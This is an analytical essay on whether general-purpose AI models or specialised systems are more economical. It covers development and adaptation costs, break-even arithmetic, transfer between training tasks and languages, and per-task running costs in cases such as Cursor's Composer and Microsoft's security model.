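*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, based on a leaked statement that the Financial Times verified. This gives only a looser upper limit on what OpenAI spent developing new models, because the total also includes the cost of running ChatGPT.

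Barnett's $999 billion was an invented number, but it no longer looks absurd. Tom's Hardware added up the computing contracts named in Anthropic's prospectus, some of which run until 2036, and got roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total. Only part of either total belongs in G, because Anthropic will use much of the capacity to serve customers.

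The cost of adaptation varies much more. DeepSeek's $10,000 for fine-tuning its V3 model covers little besides machine time. Preparing the data can cost far more. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of the legal assistant CoCounsel. Lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for its fine-tuning. If that took ten people working full time, each costing $200,000 a year, their work alone would have cost $1 million.

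With these rough figures of $12 billion for G and $1 million for a, the formula gives a break-even point of about 120 tasks if a comparable specialised system costs $100 million, about 1,300 if it costs $10 million, and 12,000 if it costs $2 million. The result is very sensitive to s, which is the hardest of the three to observe because companies now seldom build a language system from scratch for a single task.

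### General and dedicated technologies

Economists studied this choice long before language models. The standard reference is Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998), *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*. A dedicated technology serves one market, while a general one, such as the steam engine, serves many but needs adapting to each. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in general purpose technologies as a firm long-term strategy*, restate the main argument. A general technology has more potential buyers because many sectors can use it. This larger market can support companies that make only the general technology and sell it to others to build into their products.

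Drexler also based his case on the division of labour, but he divided the work by subject, with chemistry in one system and finance in another. Here one group of companies makes the common base and another adapts it, which is largely how AI companies have divided the work. For example, OpenAI supplies models, and firms such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters fine-tune them with legal data and sell the result to lawyers.

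Whether a general technology is worth building depends on how buyers are spread across markets. Conti and colleagues imagine 100 firms in ten markets. Demand is "broad" if each market has ten firms, and "deep" if one market has 91 and each of the others has one. Suppose each firm would pay $1 million and adapting the technology to a market costs $2 million. With broad demand, every market is worth serving because each brings in $10 million. With deep demand, the nine small markets would bring in only $1 million each, so only the big one is worth serving, and a supplier might as well build a dedicated technology for it.

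Conti and colleagues tested this on American laser manufacturers between 1993 and 2001. Some made general lasers, which have many applications, and sold them to companies that built complete laser systems. Others made lasers for few uses or built the systems themselves. Established firms were more likely to keep selling general lasers to other companies if potential buyers were spread evenly across markets and if the firm had invested heavily in research. The researchers had expected both conditions to matter, the second because adapting a laser to a new market takes technical skill as well as knowledge of the customers.

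Counting tasks can therefore make generality look more profitable than it is. An economy may contain thousands of cognitive tasks, but if most of the money is in a few of them, a developer could earn most of it with a few specialised systems. Demand for AI in 2026 was more concentrated than the range of possible uses suggests. Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that used Claude for writing software and for office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. But office work is a very broad category, so this demand was not a single market.

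Companies may invest too little in a general technology even when it would be worth its cost to the economy as a whole. A better model makes applications more profitable to build, and more applications make the model more profitable to improve. But the model's developer and the application makers don't receive all the profit they create for each other. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) concludes that if the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late". The break-even formula doesn't account for this problem because it counts all the savings as if they went to whoever pays G.

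### How many companies can pay for it

High fixed costs also limit the number of suppliers. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a company must spend $12 billion a year to keep up with the best models. At most five companies can cover their costs. If keeping up becomes three times as expensive and customers pay no more, only one can. Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale and scope to push the market toward fewer suppliers. Barnett went further and wrote that a developer whose model had a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have practically no market share.

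In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as the single leader, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a popular comparison based on users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists expect this when rivals sell near-identical products, because they undercut each other until no profit is left.

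Such competition is good for users but leaves nothing to pay for G. It can't last unless investors keep covering the losses or some companies give up, so fierce competition in 2024 is weak evidence against later concentration. xAI's success mainly shows that newcomers can catch up if they have enough money.

By 2026 at least one developer had a comfortable margin. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, and serving its customers cost $2.4 billion. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to its sales partners, it kept 66 cents. Competition had clearly not driven prices down to running costs. But Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, and a shortage of computing power tends to keep prices up whether there are many suppliers or few.

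Market concentration would affect how quickly a general system spreads. A single supplier could charge each user almost s − a, because at any higher price the user would do better to build a specialised system. If adaptation costs $1 billion and a specialised system costs $10 billion, as Barnett assumes, the charge could approach $9 billion a task, and tasks worth less than about $10 billion would remain unautomated. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) argues that the productivity gains economists expect from AI depend on affordable access, and therefore on whether new suppliers can enter and customers can switch cheaply.

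### Private data and physical work

Barnett's example assumes that every adaptation costs the same $1 billion, which is probably its least realistic feature. Qian and colleagues note that general-purpose models often fall short in medicine and law because the relevant data are confidential. The developer can't include these data in pre-training, so each hospital or law firm has to prepare its own.

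Private software poses a similar problem. Morgan Stanley found that commercial AI coding tools couldn't modernise its old programs, some of which were written in the bank's own programming languages, so it developed a tool in-house. Hasan and colleagues report that the tool saved the bank's developers 280,000 hours in its first few months. The adaptation was well worth paying for, but it still required a separate project.

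Staff need to adapt too. Hasan and colleagues cite research in which people gained only modestly from upgrading to GPT-4 from its predecessor without training in how to work with AI. The training often improved results more than the better model did. Some of these costs would also arise with a specialised system. Those would raise s and a equally and leave the break-even point unchanged, so only the costs specific to adapting a general model count against it.

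Physical work may be harder still. A general-purpose model might help a robot understand an instruction to stack boxes, but someone must still build the robot, collect experience of handling boxes and test that it works safely around people. In Barnett's example, where a specialised system costs $1 trillion, the break-even point rises from one task to ten if adaptation costs $900 billion. If a specialised system costs $10 billion and adaptation costs $9 billion, the break-even point rises from 111 tasks to 999.

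If adaptation costs vary between tasks, the sudden spread would be only partial. An industry that spends $1 trillion a year could adapt a finished general system to 1,000 tasks a year at $1 billion each, but to only ten a year at $100 billion each. Office work might change within a year or two, while warehouse work might take decades. General AI, as defined in this report, requires only cognitive tasks, so expensive robots wouldn't delay it, but restricted access to medical and legal data could.

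### Paying for generality in stages

A developer can start earning money before it has paid all of G. Anthropic made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, though it still had an operating loss for the half-year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. So sales of earlier models have paid for much of the work on later ones.

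Suppose a developer spends Barnett's $999 billion in three equal steps, and a specialised system costs $10 billion. After the first $333 billion, the model is general enough to adapt to 50 tasks. Adapting it to all 50, at $1 billion each, brings the total to $383 billion, while 50 specialised systems would cost $500 billion. The general model is therefore cheaper at 50 tasks, well below the 111 needed to break even when all of G is spent first. If the second step raises the number of tasks to 200 and the third to 1,000, automation still accelerates, but it is spread across the three steps instead of happening all at once at the end.

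Now suppose that the first step makes only 20 tasks possible. The general model costs $353 billion and the specialised systems cost $200 billion. Customers will buy the specialised systems, so the developer of the general model needs investors who believe in the later steps. Anthropic faces a milder version of this problem. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Anthropic can pay for the next stage from sales only if they keep growing quickly.

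Barnett accepts that generality grows by degrees, as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4. He still expects automation to spread fairly suddenly, because he thinks a limited increase in training compute can take a model from doing a few valuable tasks to doing almost all of them. His arithmetic doesn't establish this. If most tasks become possible within a narrow range of spending, the general route will look much like the last column of the table. If each further group of tasks needs a much larger model, automation will be gradual even if every product is built on the same few general-purpose models.

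## Does training on many tasks help or hurt performance on each?

The break-even formula assumes that a general system does each task as well as a specialised one would. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this. They argue that because every system has finite resources, one that concentrates them on a few tasks will do those tasks better than one that spreads them over many. They see the same trade-off in nature, where an organism that can live in many environments is never ideally suited to any one of them. They conclude that we should use separate AIs to predict protein structures and to fold laundry.

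If this holds for all tasks, a specialised system should reach expert level first in every field, provided someone builds one with comparable resources.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Part of their case rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. No algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally, so an algorithm that gains on some problems must lose as much on the rest. The theorem covers searching for the best solution, and a closely related result covers learning from examples.

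Suppose a program sees two lit lamps and has to guess whether a third is lit. If every pattern of lit and unlit lamps is equally likely, either guess is right half the time. The program can do better only if it assumes something about lamps, for example that people tend to switch them on together.

So every successful learner needs assumptions that fit its problems. But the theorem applies equally to specialised and general systems. Averaged over all possible problems, a protein program does no better than a general-purpose model or random guessing. The theorem also doesn't determine how narrow the assumptions must be. The assumption that similar cases usually have similar outcomes is very broad, and it helps with medicine, law and weather forecasting.

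Real tasks are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems. A bank that knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant can distinguish about a million kinds of applicant. There are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules for predicting who will repay. Nearly all of these rules have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, and the bank will never need to learn any of those.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions of AGI that require competence at anything computable, and it is a good argument against those definitions. But general AI in this report's sense has to do only what skilled people do. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes intractable, but this too concerns the worst cases, which a travel agent or a project manager rarely faces.

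They restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. For a finite list of tasks, the result depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, 90 of which go to skills that all ten need. Ten specialised systems take 1,000 units, while one general system takes 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. If only 10 of the 100 units are common, the general system takes 10 + 10 × 90 = 910, and even a little interference between the tasks could cancel the saving.

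### General or universal?

LeCun had made a similar argument on a podcast in December 2025, where he called human generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's general-purpose models roughly qualify, but he accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from.

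Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Neither argument settles how much breadth reduces performance on each task, if at all. Hassabis's definition allows unlimited time, memory and data, which no developer has, while the small fraction of problems that people can handle includes nearly all paid work. Both sides agree that finite systems have to specialise somewhat, but they disagree about whether a system specialised in the whole range of human work should be called "general". Forecasters don't need to settle that question.

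### How one task changes another

Translating a letter and summarising it both require working out who did what to whom. A model that learns both tasks can use the same internal representation of the text for each, so training on translation may improve its summaries. This effect is called transfer, or negative transfer when training on one task makes the model worse at another.

Both effects come from the way training adjusts a model's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections. Training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of the model's mistakes. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a standard approximation for what a step on task A does to task B:

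change in B's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two tasks. To get g_A · g_B, we multiply the gradients entry by entry and add the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.01 and g_A = (3, 1). If g_B = (2, −1), the sum is 6 − 1 = 5, and B's loss falls by 0.05. If g_B = (−1, 1), the sum is −3 + 1 = −2, and B's loss rises by 0.02. In the second case the gradients conflict because the two tasks need the first parameter to change in opposite directions.

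A larger model can often avoid such a conflict by using different parameters for the two tasks, while in a small model the tasks compete for the same parameters. So the harm from negative transfer depends on the model's capacity as well as on the tasks.

### Experts inside one model

Developers can also build the separation in, as they did in the translation network that Drexler cited. In such a network, called a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few subnetworks, or experts, for each fragment of text. Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters that it always uses and 64 experts with 1 billion each, and the router picks two experts per fragment. The model stores 68 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for any one fragment.

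Goldfeder and colleagues take the use of these mixture-of-experts models as a concession that tasks do better with separate parameters. Someone who expects general systems to win can cite the same models, because customers still get one system that accepts any request. The experts also needn't match human professions. The translation network's experts handled features of grammar, which appear in both contracts and chemistry textbooks.

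Goldfeder and colleagues write that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match the protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for instance by routing. That exception is a large concession, because it limits their argument to how a capable system must be organised internally. The argument is then compatible with one general-purpose model that outperforms every separate program.

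### Adding languages

Languages make a good test of breadth, because researchers can add them to a model and measure what happens to those already there. They call the usual result the "curse of multilinguality": in a model of fixed size, quality in each language declines as the number of languages grows. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to measure it, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and tests in 48 languages. They fitted this formula:

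loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text per language. L, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so more languages require a larger model. The exponent −0.04 is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as languages are added, because the model also learns from the others.

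Doubling the number of languages without losing quality requires a model about 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much training text in total, according to InfoQ (2026). Longpre and colleagues calculate that quadrupling the number requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text, which is 32% less text per language.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Four separate models, each covering as many languages as the original one, would take four times the compute. The single broad model saves only about 4% in training, and it is 40% larger than each of the four, so it uses more compute for every answer. This result is far from both Barnett's example, in which a general system cost slightly less than a single specialised one, and the steep decline we would expect from the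 energy argument.

These figures are averages over very different languages. Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others when a model learns two at once. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. Even pairs with the same writing system interfered with each other slightly on average, scoring −0.23, where a negative score means interference. Pairs with different writing systems averaged −0.39. Help was often one-sided, and unless two languages were closely related, the benefit in one direction did not predict the benefit in the other.

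Another experiment compared fine-tuning a multilingual model for a single language with training a new model on that language alone. With models of 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave better results at first, but the single-language model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the language. This happened even though the comparison left out the compute used to train the multilingual model.

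So a specialised model can outperform a general one at equal compute if it has enough data, but many languages don't have enough. For Hindi and Swahili, the models had to train on the same text repeatedly, and each repetition helped less than the last.

Robots with different bodies seem to show a similar pattern. The Open X-Embodiment project of 2023 pooled recordings from many laboratories and many types of robot. A model trained on the pool did better than a laboratory's own method when that laboratory had little data. When a laboratory had plenty of data, the pool helped a large model but not a much smaller one. In 2025, Physical Intelligence found that π0.5, its model for household robots, did worse at chores when the training data left out other kinds of robot. Both results concern transfer between robots, which have much more in common than unrelated tasks such as doing laundry and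 studying proteins.

### Does practice in mathematics help with anything else?

Since 2025, researchers have tested transfer most often with mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

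Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not become better at other things. They then trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating solutions, and found that the method greatly affected its other abilities. Reinforcement learning raised its programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% and left its instruction-following score about the same (69.2% before, 70.0% after). Imitating solutions lowered those scores to 21.9% and 42.3%.

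The encouraging half of this result has only partly held up. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems from the same collection to train Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the models' scores in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after |
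|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Use of software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

In science, planning and tool use, the same training moved the two models' scores in opposite directions. Qwen3 also became clearly worse at following instructions, which Huan and colleagues had not found. The size of a gain can depend on how researchers test the model before training. Both groups measured about 65% for Qwen3 in planning after training, but before training Huan and colleagues had measured 10.7% and Cheng and colleagues 54.3%. Most of the planning gain that Huan and colleagues found may therefore have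 little to do with mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to changes in how often a model uses each strategy. Suppose a model uses strategy A on 40% of problems, B on 30%, C on 20% and D on 10%, and is then trained on mathematics problems that reward only A and B. In the idealised limit of their theory, training removes C and D and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model uses B in 30 / 70 = 43% of cases. Its success rate rises from 30% to 43% on a new task where only B works, and falls from 20% to zero on one where only C works.

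They found some direct evidence for this narrowing. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the trained Qwen3 used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24. About one answer in eight followed an approach that the untrained model had not used in 16 attempts at that question, so training did more than remove approaches. The narrowing can hurt performance even within mathematics. On a 2024 competition for school students, the trained model solved 33% of problems at the first attempt, up from 16%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 83%, while the untrained model solved 90%.

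### Several subjects at once

Cheng and colleagues also added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics. The version of Qwen3 trained on both scored 30.2% on competitive programming, compared with 23.6% for the version trained only on mathematics. It also scored higher on the mathematics competition, 46.2% compared with 33.1%, even though both versions trained for the same number of steps and it spent less time on mathematics. It was slightly worse at following instructions, which neither set of problems had taught it.

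Training on almost any subject seems to improve a model's mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. Its mathematics score rose by 26 percentage points after training on mathematics and by 24 after training on logic. Logic benefited much less from other subjects. The model scored 98% on logic problems after training on logic, but no more than 33% after training on anything else. The researchers suspect that pre-training had included a great deal of mathematics but few logic problems of this type, so training on any kind of reasoning brought out mathematical ability that was already there. If so, part of what looks like transfer comes from abilities the model already had.

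The order of training mattered as well. A model that learned mathematics first and science second scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 78% in mathematics and only 25% in science, because the later training in mathematics erased much of what it had learned about science. Mixing problems from different subjects avoided most of this damage. One model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80%, 40% and 95%, while three models each trained on one subject scored 83%, 38% and 88%, so training on all three subjects together hurt mathematics slightly and helped logic more.

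Yang, Liu and colleagues got even better results from mixing tasks. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on problems from six areas, including programming, logic and questions about tables. A model trained on all six improved more in every area than any model trained on only one, including the model trained on that area alone. The single-area models had only 1,000 problems each, so they had a lot to gain from other data. Some areas also helped others more than the rest did. Training on tables raised scores on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0.

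Yang, Liu and colleagues then used a program that compared the gradients of the six areas during training and chose more problems from areas whose gradients aligned with the others. The program also took into account how much the model was currently learning. This method raised average scores by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points over simpler schedules and added less than 1% to the training time. Developers can therefore reduce interference without slowing training much, at least in small models.

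Much office work has no answer that a program can check, so developers train models for it using a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model became nearly as good at mathematics and programming as models trained on mathematics. Training on tasks with checkable answers transferred less well, and soon stopped improving open-ended responses. A company that trains a model only on mathematics and code may therefore not get one that writes good essays.

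All these models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the leading systems of 2026 are probably far larger. Larger models have more capacity to keep tasks apart, so these experiments may overstate the interference that leading developers face. The gains from training on other subjects could shrink too, since a large model has already learned much of what that training would add.

### Knowing less about proteins

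In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson but reject the common reading of it as an argument for general systems. They write that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts how they fold, but the program will still benefit from working only on proteins.

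The distinction is sound, because a developer can leave out every rule of biochemistry and still train only on proteins, much as Longpre and colleagues trained models only on Hindi. Those single-language models performed better at equal compute once they had enough text, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues.

In practice, specialised and general models seldom get equal compute, so a specialised model can use compute more efficiently and still reach a capability later. The compute was unequal, for example, when GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at finance. Suppose a specialised model needs half as much compute as a general one to reach expert level in some field. The general model will still get there first if its developer uses ten times as much compute, which the developer can afford if customers in ten or more fields will pay for the result.

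### When breadth is cheap

Adding a task to a general model takes little extra training if the task has few examples of its own but depends on skills the model already has. To draft tenancy agreements in Swahili, for example, a model that has learned Swahili from other texts and contract drafting from other languages needs to learn only the local rules, whereas a specialised model would have very little training data.

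Training on many tasks hurts performance more on a task that has abundant data and little in common with the others. Learning to fold laundry probably teaches a model nothing about proteins. A large model with good routing might learn both without doing much worse at either, but its developer would have no technical reason to combine them. Training on many tasks also does more harm when a model must stay small, for example to run on a phone, or when it learns the tasks one after another, since learning later tasks can erase what it learned from earlier ones.

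Most cognitive work is more like the tenancy agreement example than the protein one, because it means reading, writing and reasoning about a subject with limited records. The experiments give little reason to expect specialised systems to come first for these tasks. In fields with plentiful data and a structure of their own, a specialised system has a real technical advantage and may well come first if someone will pay for it.

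## Is a specialised system cheaper to run, and does the advantage last?

Whether anyone pays for a specialised system depends partly on what it costs to run. A program that reads X-rays only as well as a general-purpose model could still be worth building if it costs two dollars less per X-ray. But the hospital would need enough X-rays for the savings to cover the cost of building the program, and those savings would shrink if the general-purpose model got cheaper.

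### What one answer costs

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it does arithmetic with its weights (another word for its parameters). Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, count the operations in a standard model as

operations per token = P + 2 × n_L × n_H × d_h × L

P is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and L is the number of earlier tokens it takes into account. The other symbols are the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer, and the size of each head. Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose model, uses about 1.72 billion weights per token, which requires about 1.72 billion operations. Taking 16,000 earlier tokens into account adds 1.88 billion, for a total of 3.6 billion per new token. A model that uses 70 billion weights per token does at least 70 billion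 operations for each one, even for a simple task such as deciding whether an email is spam.

Shrinking a model saves less than this count suggests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company Exstill is designing a chip for small models, ran Qwen3-1.7B on NVIDIA's B300, a chip for large AI systems. With one user, each token took 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone, and with sixteen users, 391 times as much. Most of the energy went into moving data from memory and running layers of software. The software adds more than a millisecond per token however small the model is. So a specialist with a tenth of the weights can cost more than a tenth as much to run.

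The cost of a whole task also depends on the number of tokens. *The Harness Effect* (2026) gives this formula for an agent that works in steps:

cost = sum over all steps of (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)

At each step, the agent sends the model the entire record of its work so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent sends 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. Commercial agents therefore read about 100 tokens for each one they write. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for input they have stored from an earlier step, so a well-designed agent can avoid much of the cost of resending the record.

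A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a cheap task. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents searched an archive of scanned financial records. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list prices, $2 per million new input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but an average attempt cost $2.45 with Argon and $0.62 with Sol. Argon read about 910,000 tokens per attempt at the full price, while Sol read nearly all its input at the lower rate for stored tokens. Argon also wrote almost six times as much as Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an output price twice as high as theirs, but an average attempt cost $1.56, less than with Argon.

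### Cheap specialists from general models

Fine-tuning saves money when it makes a small model good enough at one job to replace a large one. It can also shorten prompts, because a model trained on a firm's rules doesn't need them in its instructions every time. It doesn't shrink the model, so the cost per token stays the same. Distillation does produce a smaller model, by training it on a large model's outputs, such as its answers to 100,000 customer emails.

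*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues that small, specialised models can do most of the work inside AI agents. An agent calls its language model repeatedly for a few narrow jobs, such as turning a request into a command for another program. Belcak and colleagues propose recording these calls, fine-tuning small models on the records, and keeping the large model for open-ended conversation and reasoning. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning the smaller model takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

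NVIDIA sells chips for both large and small models, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either, but the paper recommends some of NVIDIA's own small models and software. Much of the evidence also compares models of different ages. The SmolLM2 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but by then customers could also buy newer large models. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge evidence that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even one trained specifically for the task.

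Several of their examples are small but not specialised, and some specialised models are very large.

| | General-purpose | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Phi-3 small (7 billion parameters) | xLAM-2-8B, strongest at calling software tools (8 billion) |
| Large | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | Composer 2.5, for programming (about 1 trillion) |

Belcak and colleagues call a model "small" if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. The definition does not depend on how many tasks the model can do.

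A general-purpose model can also be cheap to run. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), the same basic data-analysis agent cost $8.46 per task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at October 2026 list prices. The first cost is about 150 times the second, without any specialisation. Someone who compares a specialised system only with the most expensive general model may credit specialisation with a saving that a cheaper general model would also provide.

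### How many tasks it takes to break even

Suppose a specialist costs F to make, and each task costs c_g with the general system and c_s with the specialist. The specialist saves c_g − c_s each time, so it pays for itself after

F / (c_g − c_s) tasks

With an assumed fixed cost F of $10 million, and per-task costs of $4.10 for the general system and $0.07 for the specialist, the specialist saves $4.03 per task and breaks even after about 2.5 million tasks. If the general system's price then falls tenfold to $0.41, the specialist saves only $0.34 per task and takes about 29 million tasks to break even.

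| General system, per task | Saving with a $0.07 specialist | Tasks needed to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4.10 | $4.03 | 2.5 million |
| $1.24 | $1.17 | 8.5 million |
| $0.41 | $0.34 | 29 million |
| $0.08 | $0.01 | 1 billion |
| $0.07 or less | none | never |

The formula assumes that both systems do the task equally well. If they don't, we have to add the cost of failures. Suppose the general system completes 66% of tasks, the specialist completes 62%, and each failure takes up $100 worth of a software engineer's time. The specialist's extra failures then cost $4 per task on average, which cancels almost all of the $4.03 saving. For work where mistakes cost more than this, such as a change to a bank's payment system, the general system would be cheaper overall.

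### Cursor's programming model

The prices of $4.10 and $0.07 come from a May 2026 comparison of programming agents. Cursor, which sells programming software, had released Composer 2.5, a model available only in its own products. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 62 on an index of programming tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 66 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both at very high effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) puts the cost per task at $4.10 for Opus 4.7, $4.82 for GPT-5.5 and $0.07 for the standard version of Composer.

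Independent tests of specialised models against leading general ones are rare, which makes this evidence valuable. The specialist came close but still lost to both general models on quality, as BloombergGPT had lost to GPT-4.

Comparing Composer with general models at medium effort gives a better measure of what specialising saves than the sixtyfold difference in price. Those models cost between $1.24 and $2.21 per task, and none ranked above Composer. Cursor's default is a faster version of Composer that costs $0.44 per task, compared with $0.07 for the slower version. A customer who would otherwise use the cheapest medium-effort model saves $0.80 per task with the default version, so a specialist that costs $10 million to build needs 12.5 million tasks to break even.

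We also can't infer from these prices what the models cost to run. If Anthropic's margin of about 85% after serving costs also applied to these programming tasks, running Opus 4.7 cost it about $0.62 per task, so it could have cut its price substantially. Other prices may have been too low to last. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) cited the data company PitchBook in March as saying that AI labs' margins were still negative.

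Composer's low price is also due in large part to the general-purpose model underneath. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Further training doesn't change these numbers, so Composer needs as much computation per token as Kimi K2.5 does. Cursor's training made an inexpensive model much better at programming.

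Cursor reports that about 85% of the total compute went into its own additional training, which would be nearly six times as much as Moonshot used for the base model. F can therefore be far more than the few thousand dollars of a simple fine-tuning run. Composer's score rose by 14 points over the previous version, but most of the gain came from one of the three tests, a set of difficult software faults, where its score rose from 12% to 47%. It gained only two and three points on the other two. Composer may have improved much more at one kind of programming than at programming in general.

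### Sending hard cases to a general model

Microsoft's case for specialists depends even more on general models. In July 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that the company's new security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost on CyberGym, a test of computer security skills. But the result came from a larger system called MDASH. Kobsik (2026) explains in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* that MDASH coordinates several models and sends hard tasks to OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models.

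Microsoft has a commercial interest in the claim, since it is trying to depend less on any one family of models. The comparison is evidence that a combination of models can be cheaper and better than one general model, but it can't show that the specialist would outperform the general model on its own.

A company can arrange such a system by trying the specialist first and passing on only the tasks it can't do. If the specialist passes on a share h of the tasks, the average cost is

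c_s + h × c_g

At $0.07 per task for the specialist and $4.10 for the general model, the average cost is $0.48 if the specialist passes 10% of tasks to the general model and $2.12 if it passes half. A system can therefore cost half as much as a general model and still depend heavily on one. For example, if the specialist costs a tenth as much as the general model, a system that costs half as much sends 40% of its tasks to the general model.

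The arithmetic also assumes that the system detects its failures. A program can test code, but checking whether a legal memo has missed an important precedent is much harder. If nobody notices that the specialist has failed, the customer saves the $4.10 but receives a flawed memo.

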